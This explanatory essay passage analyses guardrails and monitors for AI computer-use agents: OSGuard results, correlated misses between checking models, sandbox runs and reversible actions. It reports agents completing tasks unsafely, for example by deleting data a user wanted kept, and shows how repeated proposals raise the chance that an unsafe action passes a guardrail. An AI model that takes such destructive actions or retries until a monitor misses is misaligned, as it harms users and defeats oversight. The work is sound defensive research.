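
Without a guardrail, the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 62.2% of 45 full tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With Gemini as the guardrail, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe ones stayed at 62.2%. The remaining 4.4% ended early because the guardrail rejected three proposals in a row. Only three of the 45 outcomes changed. One unsafe run became safe, and the guardrail stopped two others, one that had been unsafe and one that had been safe.

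Allowing three proposals gives an unsafe action more chances to pass. If a guardrail missed each unsafe action independently with a probability of 30%, and the agent made three unsafe proposals, at least one would pass 66% of the time. Feedback after each rejection helps only if it leads the agent to a safer proposal.

SafePred's much larger gains do not show that prediction would solve OSGuard's tasks. SafePred had a list of written policies, and on WASP it looked for hidden instructions from attackers. In OSGuard's tasks, the guardrail has to identify which files, settings or records the user would want to keep. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan did not test a guardrail that predicts consequences.

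### Remedies that remain untested here

None of these studies tests whether an agent makes better decisions when it shrinks the scores toward a prior, penalizes disagreement among separately trained simulators, or scores the chosen action again with new simulated runs. Ni and colleagues varied the number of candidates, but they did so to measure the simulator's usefulness, not to find a safe limit on that number.

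Shrinkage would be fairly easy to try, because a system like WorldEvolver already records predictions and outcomes. Suppose an agent has taken 400 actions with a predicted risk of zero, and 12 of them caused harm. It could report a risk of about 3% for the next such action instead of zero. This figure reflects model error because it comes from real outcomes, and selection bias because the agent chose those actions the same way it will choose the next one. If the agent started comparing 20 candidates instead of two, 3% would probably be too low. And where a single harmful outcome is unacceptable, the agent can't collect such a record.

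### What an independent check could be

The simplest independent check is to ask a different language model, but two models may make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 30% of unsafe actions, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Then

probability that both miss = 0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7

The share of unsafe actions that both models miss is 9% if their misses are unrelated and 19.5% if the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5. In the second case, the new model misses 65% of the unsafe actions that the first model missed, although it misses only 30% of unsafe actions overall.

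Models can share errors because they learned from similar text, or because one learned from another's answers, as SafePred's smaller model did. They can also lack the same information. In the Diplomacy experiment, all four simulators overestimated the agent's success when they did not have the other players' orders, even though the simulators came from two developers. In OSGuard, the agent and guardrail also came from different developers, and Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guardrails to recognize. Neither study measured r, so how much a second model adds is still unknown.

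A sandbox run carries out the action in a copy of the real system, so it does not depend on a language model's prediction. A program can compare files, permissions and settings before and after the run, as OSGuard's scoring does. In the YouTube example, it would detect that other browsing history had disappeared. Someone still has to specify what must not change, and the copy may lack other users, outside services or recent data. If the copy is exact and always responds the same way, the agent can test many actions without selecting for luck. But if outcomes vary from run to run, each new attempt gives a bad action another chance to pass.

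When no good copy of the system exists, the agent may be able to try the action on the real one in a way it can undo. It can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or inspect the result of a database change before making it permanent. This also tests parts of the system that a sandbox leaves out. It works only if the harm shows up while the agent can still reverse the action. A broken Python installation may go unnoticed until another program needs it, and an agent cannot take back an email once someone has read it.
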